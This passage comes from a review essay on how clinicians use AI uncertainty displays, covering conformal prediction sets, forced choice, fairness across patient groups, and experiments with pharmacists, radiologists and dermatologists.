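In their example, label A has a probability of 40%, B 35% and C 25%. The expert never confuses B with C, but mistakes either of them for A 40% of the time. When the truth is A, the expert is equally likely to choose any of the three. The best set a conformal procedure can offer is the full list, from which the expert chooses correctly 49% of the time. With only B and C to choose from, the expert gets every B and C right, for an overall accuracy of 60%.

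This improvement would be hard to defend in a clinic. If the labels were diagnoses, 40 of 100 such patients would have A, and a doctor choosing from the full list would correctly diagnose about 13 of them. With the set {B, C}, she would diagnose none of them correctly, so the set would cause counterfactual harm to about 13% of patients. The set that gives the highest accuracy omits the most likely diagnosis and has only 60% coverage.

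De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the most accurate set is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case when there are many labels. They instead build the set one label at a time, adding whichever label most improves the expert's estimated accuracy. In their tests, this method did as well as checking every possible set.

The gains over conformal sets were small on noisy photographs. At the lowest noise level, the simulated expert was right 95.7% of the time with either method. At the level used in the experiment with 2,751 people, accuracy rose from 91.9% to 92.5%, and at the highest level it rose from 86.0% to 87.4%. The simulated expert behaved exactly as the method assumed, so real people might gain less.

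In a test on artificial data, the new sets were a third to a half as likely as conformal sets to contain both the correct label and the label that experts most often confused with it. That makes choosing easier, but a doctor often needs to see both. If melanoma and an unusual mole look alike, a doctor who sees only one of them on the list may not order the biopsy that would tell them apart.

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) extends forced choice to groups. The method selects which experts to consult on each case and excludes anyone whose first answer is outside the set. It improved accuracy in simulations based on people's previously recorded answers about photographs. In a hospital, however, it would exclude the colleagues most likely to notice that the correct diagnosis was missing from the set.

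### Starting with the person's own list

Another way to protect people's correct answers is to ask for them first. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, a person proposes a set of possible answers, and the AI removes some and adds others. The AI should rarely remove the correct answer if the person included it, and should often add it if the person left it out. The paper calls removing a correct answer that the person included "counterfactual harm", though here the term refers to losing that answer from the set, not to giving a wrong final answer.

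The researchers prove that the shortest sets meeting both goals come from applying two cut-offs to each label's true probability. In practice, they have to use a model's estimates of these probabilities. Suppose the AI keeps a label the doctor proposed if its probability is at least 5%, but adds a new one only if its probability is at least 30%. If the doctor lists mole and keratosis, and the model gives melanoma 50%, mole 47% and keratosis 3%, the AI removes keratosis, keeps mole and adds melanoma.

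The cut-off for removing labels is calculated from calibration cases where the person's set contained the true label, and the cut-off for adding labels from cases where it didn't. The better the doctors are, the fewer cases there are for calculating the second cut-off. If their sets contain the true label 87% of the time, only about 13 of 100 calibration cases can be used for it.

In the medical test, the "doctor's" lists came from synthetic patient records produced by a rule-based program. These lists of up to two diagnoses contained the true one 87% of the time. After GPT-5 edited them, they contained it 93% of the time and averaged 1.65 diagnoses. The older GPT-4o also reached 93%, but its lists averaged 3.14 diagnoses. Without the starting lists, GPT-4o needed about nine diagnoses to reach 90%, so even imperfect lists helped it.

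The study did not include live users, who may change their behaviour. A doctor who knows that the AI will fill in gaps might write shorter lists, so the old calibration cases would no longer represent her. The researchers offer a version that adjusts the cut-offs after each case, but this requires the true diagnosis, which may take weeks to establish.

In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) extended the method to conversations and tested it with 50 online participants. Each participant completed 20 trials of counting shapes in a crowded image. They saw the image for one second and guessed a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI model with a noisy copy of the image then produced a conformal set. Participants saw the image again for half a second, revised their range, received an updated set and gave a final answer,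 which did not have to come from the AI's set.

When people's first range contained the right number, they abandoned that number in 5.1% of trials if the AI's sets also included it, and in 35.3% if the AI had wrongly left it out. When their first range was wrong, they found the right number in 35.8% of trials if the AI's set contained it and in 6.4% if it didn't. These figures come from different versions of the system, and difficult images may have caused some of the AI's omissions as well as people's mistakes.

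Participants were randomly assigned to versions, which gives stronger evidence. People abandoned correct guesses more often with a version that could leave out the right number in up to 30% of trials than with one limited to 5%, so controlling what the AI removes affects people's final answers. But even when the AI's set included the right number, people who had missed it usually did not adopt it, perhaps because they were attached to their first guess or because the set contained too many other numbers.

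The paper's medical test used language models instead of human participants. One played a doctor who knew the patient's age and a few symptoms, and another played an AI assistant with different evidence. The simulated doctor also abandoned correct diagnoses more often when the limit was looser.

Conversation adds the risk that a doctor's mistakes will influence the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that adding a clinician's reasoning can make a language model's recommendations better or worse. In the single-round method for choosing among labels, the model calculates its probabilities without seeing the person's list. Its probabilities in the conversational version depend on everything said so far, so a confident but wrong doctor could pull them towards her mistake.

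### Whether a doctor could be bound to a set

Noorani and colleagues start from the premise that people, not AI systems, are accountable for decisions. Requiring people to choose from the set is hard to reconcile with this. If a doctor is convinced that a patient has melanoma but the set contains only mole and keratosis, she has to record a diagnosis she believes is false. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for that diagnosis, and the hospital would struggle to defend preventing the right one.

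Straitouri and colleagues compared forced choice to aircraft systems that restrict what pilots can do. But an aircraft system can block an action because it would be dangerous at that moment, whereas a prediction set excludes a diagnosis only because a model gave it a low probability. Straitouri and colleagues accept that experts should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances, but the doctor would then have to recognise those circumstances, which is the kind of judgement forced choice was supposed to spare her.

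If a prediction set contains only one diagnosis, a doctor required to choose from it has to accept the model's diagnosis. *Give Me a Choice* (2024) found that participants whose AI support let them select only one action decided faster and more accurately than those with two, four or six options. But they felt less autonomous, and they found the task less meaningful than people with two or six options did. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between two, four and six options, so the benefit appeared only when one option was left.

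Some designs restrict choice only partly. The system in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* can be adjusted to allow anything from every action to only the AI's top choice. A hospital could also let doctors choose an answer outside the prediction set if they record the finding that justifies it or ask a colleague to look at the case. This might discourage casual overruling while still letting doctors act on information the model lacks, but none of these studies tested such a rule.

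Strict forced choice is easier to justify when someone can check the work before it affects a patient. One example is tagging medical notes with standard terms, where there are many possible labels and a reviewer can correct a wrong one later.

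## Whether sets help some groups more than others

A display that raises doctors' average accuracy can still help them more with some patients than with others. If a skin model learned mostly from photographs of pale skin, its prediction sets for darker-skinned patients may be longer, omit the true diagnosis more often, or both. In 2020, Yaniv Romano and colleagues proposed a fairness standard called equalised coverage, under which sets contain the true answer equally often for every protected group. Many researchers adopted it. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) applied it to photographs of skin conditions, with patients grouped by skin tone. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) calls equalised coverage a "pragmatic compromise", because coverage cannot be guaranteed for each individual.

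The usual way to equalise coverage across groups is to divide the calibration cases by group and compute a separate cut-off for each group. Cresswell et al. tested whether people who use the resulting sets make equally good decisions about every group.

### Three trials with 600 people

The researchers recruited 600 online participants, 200 for each of three tasks, and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a person for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options. In another, they read a short biography and chose from ten occupations. In the third, they listened to an actor and chose one of eight emotions. The researchers divided the people being judged into four age groups in the photograph task, and into women and men in the other two.

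For each task, 50 participants worked without help and 50 saw ordinary conformal sets, which use one cut-off for all groups. Another 50 saw equal-coverage sets, which use a separate cut-off for each group. The last 50 saw average-k sets, which use a single probability cut-off chosen to give a certain average length and have no conformal guarantee. All the sets aimed for 90% coverage. Each participant had 20 practice cases and 50 test cases, and saw the correct answer after each one.

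The table shows each group's gain over unaided people as an odds ratio. If unaided people are right 70% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.37 means people with sets are right about 76% of the time, and an odds ratio of 0.91 means they are right about 68% of the time.

| Task | Group | Ordinary sets | Equal-coverage sets | Average-k sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Under 25 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
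| Photographs | 25–65 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| Photographs | Over 65 | 1.08 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Photographs | Age unclear | 1.06 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| Biographies | Women | 1.46 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Biographies | Men | 1.63 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| Recordings | Women | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| Recordings | Men | 1.36 | 1.12 | 1.30 |

Ordinary sets helped people most with photographs of the young, whom the model also classified best. Equalising coverage across groups made the gains more unequal in all three tasks. Cresswell et al. measure this inequality by dividing the largest odds ratio in a task by the smallest. Switching from ordinary sets to equal coverage raised this figure from 1.26 to 1.51 for photographs, from 1.12 to 1.33 for biographies and from 1.01 to 1.28 for recordings.

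The estimates for older people are very uncertain. Only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs showed someone who looked over 65, so each participant saw about three. The apparent harm from equal-coverage sets (0.91) could easily be due to chance. The ratio comparing gains across groups can never be below 1, so random variation alone will make gains look unequal, especially with four groups. Cresswell et al. treat this ratio as a descriptive statistic and give no confidence interval. The better evidence is that the results of all three tasks were in the direction the researchers had predicted, although that would happen one time in eight if equal coverage made no difference.

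### Why equal coverage can widen the gap

Suppose a skin clinic sees 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients, and its model diagnoses the older ones less accurately. Without prediction sets, the doctors correctly diagnose 750 of the younger patients and 650 of the older ones. The table gives invented results for the same doctors with sets. For simplicity, the doctors never make a correct diagnosis that the set omits.

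| Patients | Cut-off | Sets with the true diagnosis | Average labels | Right when it is there | Correct diagnoses | Change from unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | Same for all | 950 | 2.0 | 84% | 798 | +48 |
| Older | Same for all | 850 | 2.3 | 80% | 680 | +30 |
| Younger | One per group | 900 | 1.5 | 90% | 810 | +60 |
| Older | One per group | 900 | 3.5 | 72% | 648 | −2 |

Raising coverage for older patients from 85% to 90% makes their sets longer, and the sets include the true diagnosis for 50 more patients. But the doctors choose less accurately from all the older patients' sets, so correct diagnoses in this group fall by 32. Younger patients lose some coverage but get shorter sets, and the doctors do better with these.

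Whether equal coverage helps older patients depends on how well doctors choose from longer sets. If doctors chose correctly from them at least 76% of the time, instead of 72%, older patients would get more correct diagnoses than with ordinary sets. Specialists may well reach 76%, since wrong labels probably distract them less.

### Equal set size as an alternative

Cresswell et al. recommend equalising the average set size across groups, or the share of singletons. They found that gains were more equal when set sizes were more similar, whereas differences in coverage showed no clear relationship with fairness. The figures for each kind of set mostly fit this:

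| Task | Sets | Coverage gap (points) | Set size gap (labels) | Largest gain ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Ordinary | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Equal-coverage | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Photographs | Average-k | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Ordinary | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Equal-coverage | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Biographies | Average-k | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
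| Recordings | Ordinary | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Recordings | Equal-coverage | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| Recordings | Average-k | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

The average-k sets for biographies are an exception. They were almost exactly the same length for women and men, yet the gains were as unequal as with equal coverage. Either something other than average length also matters, or the estimates are too noisy to rank the methods. None of the trials tested sets designed to be equal in size, so the recommendation is based on a correlation across nine combinations of task and method.

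Equal set size also doesn't guarantee how often a harder group's sets will be wrong. In the clinic example, the ordinary sets are already similar in size for both groups, but they omit the true diagnosis for 150 older patients and only 50 younger ones. A doctor who trusts "90% coverage" equally for everyone would be misled three times as often about older patients.

### Language models in place of people

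*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Cresswell also co-authored, extended the comparison to more conformal methods and a fourth task. Like the trials, it measured whether accuracy improves equally for each group, but it used language models instead of new human participants. The models received the photographs, biographies or recordings with a prediction set and picked an answer. Generating 60,000 answers about biographies cost $0.82.

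On the three original tasks, sets with equal coverage across groups again produced less equal gains than ordinary sets. With equal-coverage sets, the most-helped group's odds ratio exceeded the least-helped group's by 38% for photographs (9% with ordinary sets), 8.1% for biographies (6.9%) and 79% for recordings (11%).

The result for biographies depends on a statistical adjustment. With the analysis from the human trials, ordinary sets looked less fair than equal-coverage sets (27.4% against 9.9%). The ranking matched the human results only after Liu and colleagues added the adoption rate to the analysis. One reason for adding it was that the models tended to answer from the set more often than people did (98% against 94% for men's biographies with ordinary sets). But they also chose the adjustment because it reproduced the earlier finding, so the agreement on this task is weak confirmation.

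The models may also be poor substitutes for competent people. The model given the recordings identified the right emotion only 21% of the time unaided, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It was never right when it chose a label outside the set. A model that can barely do the task benefits from a set mainly because the set leaves fewer labels to guess from. Set length should therefore matter more to it than to a cardiologist reading an ECG.

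The fourth task was to guess people's income bracket from census records, with five racial groups. Equal coverage was not worse than ordinary sets on this task (17.5% against 19.4%), mainly because hardly anyone benefited. With equal coverage, the average set grew from 5.4 to 7.2 of the ten brackets, and accuracy fell from 20.4% to 14.9%, which is about the same as accuracy without help.

The follow-up is more useful for showing how equalising coverage changes the sets. Ordinary sets included the right occupation for 77 of the 91 photographs of older people. Equalising coverage raised this to 81, but it also increased the average set size from 2.9 labels to 4.3 and reduced the number of single-label sets from 17 to none. The language model's accuracy on these photographs fell from 69.5% to 65.4%, almost exactly its accuracy without sets.

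Label-clustered conformal prediction avoided this loss. It computes one cut-off for each cluster of similarly difficult labels, and ignores which group a person belongs to. Its sets contained the right occupation for 82 of the 91 photographs with an average of only 3.1 labels, and the model's accuracy rose to 72.9%. So a harder group can sometimes have higher coverage without much longer sets. In a clinic, the method could set one cut-off for diagnoses that are easy for the model and another for those that are hard. However, ordinary sets gave slightly more equal gains across groups for photographs and recordings.

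### Differences within groups

Both standards can appear to be met overall while failing for part of a group. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) equalised coverage between women's and men's biographies, then checked each occupation separately. Coverage still differed by 16 percentage points between female and male surgeons. Their method, which shifts the scores for particular combinations of sex and occupation, reduced the gap to 9 points and hardly changed the average set size.

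Average set size can mislead in a similar way. Suppose most of a clinic's female patients have obvious moles and most of its male patients have ambiguous lesions. Women's sets will be shorter on average, even if a woman with an ambiguous lesion gets a longer set than a man with the same lesion. Making the overall averages equal would lengthen women's sets further. Gao and colleagues found many such reversals in data on occupations, incomes and daily activities. They did not study medical data or how people use the sets.

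### Sets for skin lesions

Research on medical images has so far measured the sets rather than clinicians' decisions. In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) built sets with an 80% coverage target for two collections of skin photographs. One collection had eight possible diagnoses and came from mostly white patients, and the other had twelve and came from Asian patients.

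Most sets in the first collection had one or two labels, while most in the second had several. The collections differ in too many ways to tell whether clinicians would have more labels to sort through for Asian patients. Choosing among twelve diagnoses tends to produce longer sets than choosing among eight, whatever the patients' skin type. Each collection also had its own calibration cases, so the method had to lengthen the sets for the harder collection to reach the same coverage.

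Bhattacharyya and colleagues report, by age and sex, how often the true diagnosis was one of the two most likely labels in the set. In the first collection, this happened for 80% to 100% of patients with each diagnosis, for both sexes and in all three age bands. They present conformal prediction as a way to check fairness, but two age groups could differ by 20 percentage points within that range. They don't report coverage by skin type, and the Asian collection has no information on age or sex.

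### When a longer set is worth the price

Cresswell et al. counted every mistake equally in their trials. But a doctor can test for several diseases in a prediction set, and missing a dangerous one matters most, so accuracy is the wrong measure of whether the sets help older patients.

Of the 1,000 older patients in the clinic example, 100 have sets that miss the true diagnosis under equal coverage, down from 150. Their sets have 1.2 more labels on average, or 1,200 in total, so the clinic has to consider 24 extra diagnoses for each additional patient whose set includes the true one. That may be worthwhile if the disease is melanoma but not if it is a harmless rash. The worst-case rule for choosing treatments also relies on coverage, so it would protect older patients less if the clinic equalised set size instead.

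Equalizing coverage at 90% doubles the number of younger patients whose diagnosis is missing, from 50 to 100. The clinic could avoid this by setting a 90% minimum for both groups, loosening the cut-off for older patients until they reach it and leaving younger patients at 95%. Coverage would be unequal, but no patient would be less likely to have the right diagnosis on the list than with ordinary sets.

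The conflict between coverage and set size also depends on the model. If training on more photographs of older patients made the model better at diagnosing them, their sets could become smaller without losing coverage.

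## Clinicians shown a confidence score, an uncertainty warning or an interval

Besides prediction sets, other displays show clinicians how sure a model is with a percentage next to the diagnosis, a plot of the spread of probabilities or colour on the doubtful parts of an image. These displays have no coverage guarantee, but more clinicians have used them in experiments. As with prediction sets, the question is whether knowing how sure a model is helps people decide when to follow it.

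### Pharmacists checking filled prescriptions

Before dispensing a medicine, a pharmacist checks that the pills in the bottle match the prescription. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 US pharmacists to one of two kinds of AI help with this task. Each pharmacist compared photographs of filled bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected the fill, 100 times with AI and 100 times without.

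Fifteen pharmacists saw "black-box" advice, which showed whether the pills matched in imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other 15 also saw a histogram of how much the model's probabilities varied when it analysed each photograph 50 times with random parts of the network switched off. The model normally identifies 98.5% of pills correctly, but the researchers chose images on which it identified only 79% correctly. Some wrong identifications still led to the right advice, so 82 of the 100 recommendations were correct.

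The table gives the share of correct decisions. The figures without AI cover either all bottles with the wrong pills or all bottles with the right ones, and they come from a different set of images than the figures with AI.

| Pills and AI advice | Trials per person | No AI | Black-box AI | AI with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI says reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI says accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
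| Right pills, AI says accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI says reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists from advice to dispense the wrong medicine. That conclusion depends on the second row, which covers only two images. With 15 pharmacists in each group, 83.3% is 25 of 30 decisions and 76.7% is 23 of 30, so the groups differed by two decisions.

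Pooling both kinds of wrong advice gives 18 trials per person and a firmer result. Pharmacists followed wrong advice about 14% of the time with the histogram and 19% without it. They also rejected correct advice more often with the histogram (about 5%, compared with 3%). Because correct advice was much more common, overall accuracy was slightly lower with the histogram (93.1%) than with black-box advice (94.2%). Without AI it was 91.3%.

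Most of the extra mistakes were wrongful rejections. When the AI correctly advised accepting the pills, pharmacists with the histogram rejected 5.9% of them, compared with 0.8% in the black-box group. Lester and colleagues consider this acceptable because an unnecessary double-check wastes time, while the wrong medicine can injure someone.

Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how common misfilled bottles are. In the experiment, almost a quarter of the bottles held the wrong pills. Suppose that only 15 in 1,000 do, in line with the 1.5% dispensing error rate that Lester and colleagues cite, and that the AI's advice is always right. At the rates in the table, the histogram would help pharmacists catch 0.6 more misfilled bottles per 1,000 but make them reject about 50 more correct ones, or nearly 80 unnecessary rejections for each extra misfill caught. If errors were this rare, pharmacists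 would probably be less suspicious, so they would make fewer unnecessary rejections but might also catch fewer misfills.

The researchers think the histogram made pharmacists doubtful and so more likely to reject a bottle, whatever the AI advised. Three rows of the table fit this explanation, but the last doesn't, because pharmacists with the histogram were less likely to reject correct pills when the AI wrongly told them to. The histogram may therefore have helped them recognise some of the cases where the AI was less sure of its advice to reject.

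Pharmacists who saw the histogram were also 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster per bottle than the black-box group, depending on the kind of case. But the histogram group was about seven years younger on average, so the display may not be the reason they were faster.

### Radiologists and AI probabilities

A probability is the most direct way to show how sure a model is. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) showed AI probabilities to 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave their own probability on a slider and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. They saw some X-rays alone and others with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared their answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced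 chest radiologists.

The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on these findings. Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the AI never used, reduced their average error by 4%.

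Radiologists' average performance did not change with AI because gains on some cases cancelled out losses on others. They did better with AI when it gave a probability close to zero and worse when the probability was in the middle of the scale. They also did worse with AI on cases where, working without it, they had been confident that the finding was absent.

This result casts doubt on the idea that stating uncertainty will prevent over-reliance. A radiologist who sees a probability of 40% can tell that the AI's prediction is uncertain, and she could rely on her own judgement instead. To explain why radiologists didn't do this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement. Their explanation has two parts.

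First, radiologists gave the AI too little weight. On the researchers' scale, someone who combined independent evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both her own assessment and the AI's. The radiologists gave an estimated weight of 0.88 to their own assessment and 0.26 to the AI's. As a result, an AI result that by itself would justify quadrupling the odds of disease raised the radiologists' estimate of those odds by a factor of only about 1.4. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

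The second part of the model can explain why the AI made some readings worse. Radiologists treated the AI's probability as if it were independent of what they had already seen, although both came from the same X-ray. Underweighting alone can't explain the worse readings, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but stops too early still ends up closer to the truth.

Suppose 20% of patients have a certain disease. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 15%, while the AI gives 35% based on the same shadow. On its own, 35% would be evidence of disease because it is above 20%, but the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account. If the AI usually gives 60% when such a shadow is a sign of disease, then 35% is reassuring and she should lower her estimate. If she treats the AI's figure as separate evidence, she will raise her estimate instead. Radiologists'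 estimates followed this pattern in the data. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher probabilities with AI than without, whereas combining the information correctly would have lowered them.

The participants had seen 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and had to pass a comprehension test, so they probably didn't misunderstand the tool. The main findings held when the researchers changed the reference diagnoses, the financial incentives and the order of the conditions. However, every radiologist who had AI help saw probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether a bare "present" or "absent" would have done more harm.

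Conformal sets may have an advantage over numerical scores when a finding is either present or absent and the model is unsure. The set then contains both answers, so the radiologist has no number to move towards. But she also loses the information in the number, which Agarwal and colleagues estimate would be valuable if used correctly. Given how radiologists behaved, they calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI. Selective prediction, which withholds unreliable output, is a less drastic response to the same problem.

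Radiologists varied a lot, and AI improved the average accuracy of only 48% of them. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses of the experiment's participants in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Those who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more, which makes sense, because deciding how far to trust an adviser requires some idea of how often you are wrong yourself.

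### Confidence alone or with an explanation

Developers often add an explanation to a confidence score, hoping it will help users spot bad advice. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin conditions in 12 photographs each, with advice from a working model that was right about 79% of the time. One group saw only the model's prediction and confidence. The other three groups also saw either a heat map of the image, a selection of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images.

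The physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction and confidence alone, and by 17.7 points with the written explanation. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT news article about the version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation. But the 8.1-point difference in the preprint could easily be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better.

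The radiologists in Spitzer's trial showed the reverse pattern, doing better with step-by-step reasoning than with a plain answer. This may be because GPT-4 was explaining its own diagnosis in that trial. In the dermatology study, GPT-4V had to justify another model's diagnosis, so it could make a plausible case for a wrong one without any sign of the error.

Xu and colleagues also report that wrong advice barely affected the physicians. This offers limited reassurance, because the physicians had few correct answers that wrong advice could have changed. Each physician saw about 2.5 cases with wrong advice, or roughly 380 in the whole study. If they would have answered 11.5% of these correctly on their own, wrong advice could have changed only about 44 correct answers to wrong ones.

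The same problem affects the study's measure of deference. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were wrong in every case where the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of getting all of those cases wrong and being classified as deferential.

In Zewe's article, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. That may be true of specialists, but the physicians in this experiment seldom had the right diagnosis in mind. A comparison with 320 medical students is somewhat better evidence that training matters, since the students relied more on the AI than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, another university article about the study, says more cautiously that the influence of a persuasive explanation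 fades sharply with clinical training, but not completely.

The study provides little evidence on whether displaying confidence helped, because every group saw it. In a parallel experiment, 623 members of the public with no medical training tried to tell melanomas from moles, and a confidence score wasn't enough to protect them from the AI's errors. Among those who saw only the prediction and its confidence, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 points when it was wrong. Among those who also saw the written explanation, accuracy rose by 13.4 points and fell by 21.1 points.

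### When the confidence score is misleading

A confidence score can help people reject wrong answers only if the model is usually less confident when it is wrong. In the logic-puzzle experiment from *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, well-calibrated scores made people more accurate, but miscalibrated scores raised accuracy by only 2%, a gain that may have been due to chance.

Participants tended to accept confident recommendations even when these were wrong, and miscalibrated low scores led them to reject correct ones. They also rated the AI as more useful when its confidence was high. Logic puzzles require no clinical knowledge, so a doctor might be better at noticing when a confident diagnosis doesn't fit the patient. But a prediction set containing only one diagnosis can look just as confident, so clinicians might also accept it when it is wrong.

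### Whether higher trust is deserved

Researchers often count it as a success if clinicians trust an AI more after seeing its uncertainty. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine physicians to review outlines that a model had drawn around infected areas on spinal MRI scans. Each physician reviewed 15 cases with the outline alone and 15 with a coloured map showing where the model was unsure. With the map, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds.

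The 30 cases had equal numbers of good, middling and poor outlines. Ideally, the map would make physicians trust the good outlines more and the poor ones less. The average rise of 0.6 points could reflect this pattern, or physicians could have trusted all the outlines more, including the poor ones. Duan and colleagues don't report trust by outline quality, so it's unclear from the ratings whether the extra trust was deserved.

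Some of it may not have been. Physicians also rated the quality of the outlines higher with the map (3.7 compared with 3.4), although the same model drew the outlines in both conditions. The map may have made the whole system look more competent.

In a test on 50 patients, the map flagged 84% of the unreliable outlines, and about 90% of the outlines it left unflagged were reliable. In four of five cases where the model had clearly failed, the map also highlighted the area that was wrong. But the physicians only rated the outlines, so the study doesn't show whether they would have corrected more errors. The shorter review time could mean that they went straight to the doubtful areas, which would be safe, or that they skipped everything the map left unmarked and would miss errors there.

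In the pharmacist trial, Lester and colleagues report that the histogram increased pharmacists' trust in the AI, but pharmacists who saw it were less likely to follow correct advice to accept a bottle. Measuring trust alone would have missed these wrongful rejections.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of dermatologists, gives the clearest evidence that trust ratings are not an adequate measure of safety. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to adopt correct advice when they had been wrong, but less likely to keep their own correct answer when the advice was wrong. Higher trust was therefore associated with more deference in general, and there was no sign of better judgement about when to defer.

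### Dermatologists who ignored good advice

Küper and colleagues' main result contrasts with the findings of the experiments on automation bias. They asked 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15.5 years' experience, to judge on a scale from 0 to 100 whether each of 24 skin lesions was benign or malignant. For each lesion, the dermatologists then saw an answer on a similar scale, supposedly from an AI, and could revise their own. The researchers had prepared these answers and made five of them wrong.

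| First answer | AI advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |

The dermatologists adopted correct advice in only 10% of the cases where it would have helped, and kept their own right answer in 86% of the cases where the advice was wrong. For every time they switched from a right answer to a wrong one, they failed to adopt helpful advice about 15 times. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, while always following the AI would have given 79%. Members of the public in Schemmer and colleagues' study of hotel reviews adopted correct advice more often, about 30% of the time.

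The scoring somewhat overstates how often the dermatologists ignored advice. Küper and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. A dermatologist who moved from 25 to 55 after correct advice that a lesion was malignant would count as having ignored it. But the cut-offs can't explain most of the result, since on average the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the advice.

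The dermatologists also had little reason to trust the advice in one case more than in another. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate overall, but the researchers had set its apparent confidence at random within a narrow range, so it did not indicate whether a particular answer was right. Dermatologists might have adopted more of the AI's safer answers if the display had distinguished them from the riskier ones. Real uncertainty is therefore worth showing when clinicians rely too little on AI, as well as when they rely on it too much.

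Answering first may also have made the dermatologists reluctant to change their answers, which were still on the screen when the AI's appeared next to them. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study, who made their second estimate at least two weeks after the first, gave the AI a weight of 0.44. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the dermatologists' lower weight is what one would expect if people defend an answer they have just given.

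Copenhagen Academy for Medical Education and Simulation's planned trial, *Human-AI Uncertainty Callibration for Improved Skin Lesion Segmentation* (NCT07468357), will test whether uncertainty estimates tailored to the individual doctor work better than standard ones. The plan is to recruit 50 board-certified dermatologists. Each will give a diagnosis and a level of certainty, see the AI's most likely diagnosis with a percentage for its uncertainty, and then have a chance to revise their own diagnosis and certainty. The percentage will come from a standard model for half of the dermatologists and, for the rest, from a model trained partly on that dermatologist's own earlier answers.

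Personal tailoring is plausible, since radiologists who judged their own accuracy realistically gained more from AI. But both groups will see an uncertainty figure, so the trial can't show whether such a figure is better than none. The investigators expect the personalised model to make dermatologists more certain, which would be an improvement only if the added certainty is in correct diagnoses. In mid-2026, the registry listed the trial as not yet enrolling.

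### From confidence scores to prediction intervals

All the experiments above concerned diagnoses, yes-or-no decisions or outlines on an image. None showed clinicians a prediction interval for a quantity such as a drug dose or length of stay, so any conclusions about intervals must be indirect.

As with the threshold for tumour cells, an interval matters most when it crosses a point at which the decision changes. Suppose a hospital reserves a rehabilitation bed for any patient likely to stay more than seven days. A clinician shown an interval of three to nine days could reduce it to its midpoint, six days, and decide that no bed is needed. This is a real possibility because pathologists tended to blend their own estimate with the AI's number. An experiment could test for it by varying the interval's width while keeping the midpoint the same. Clinicians who use the interval properly should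 give the AI less weight as the interval gets wider.

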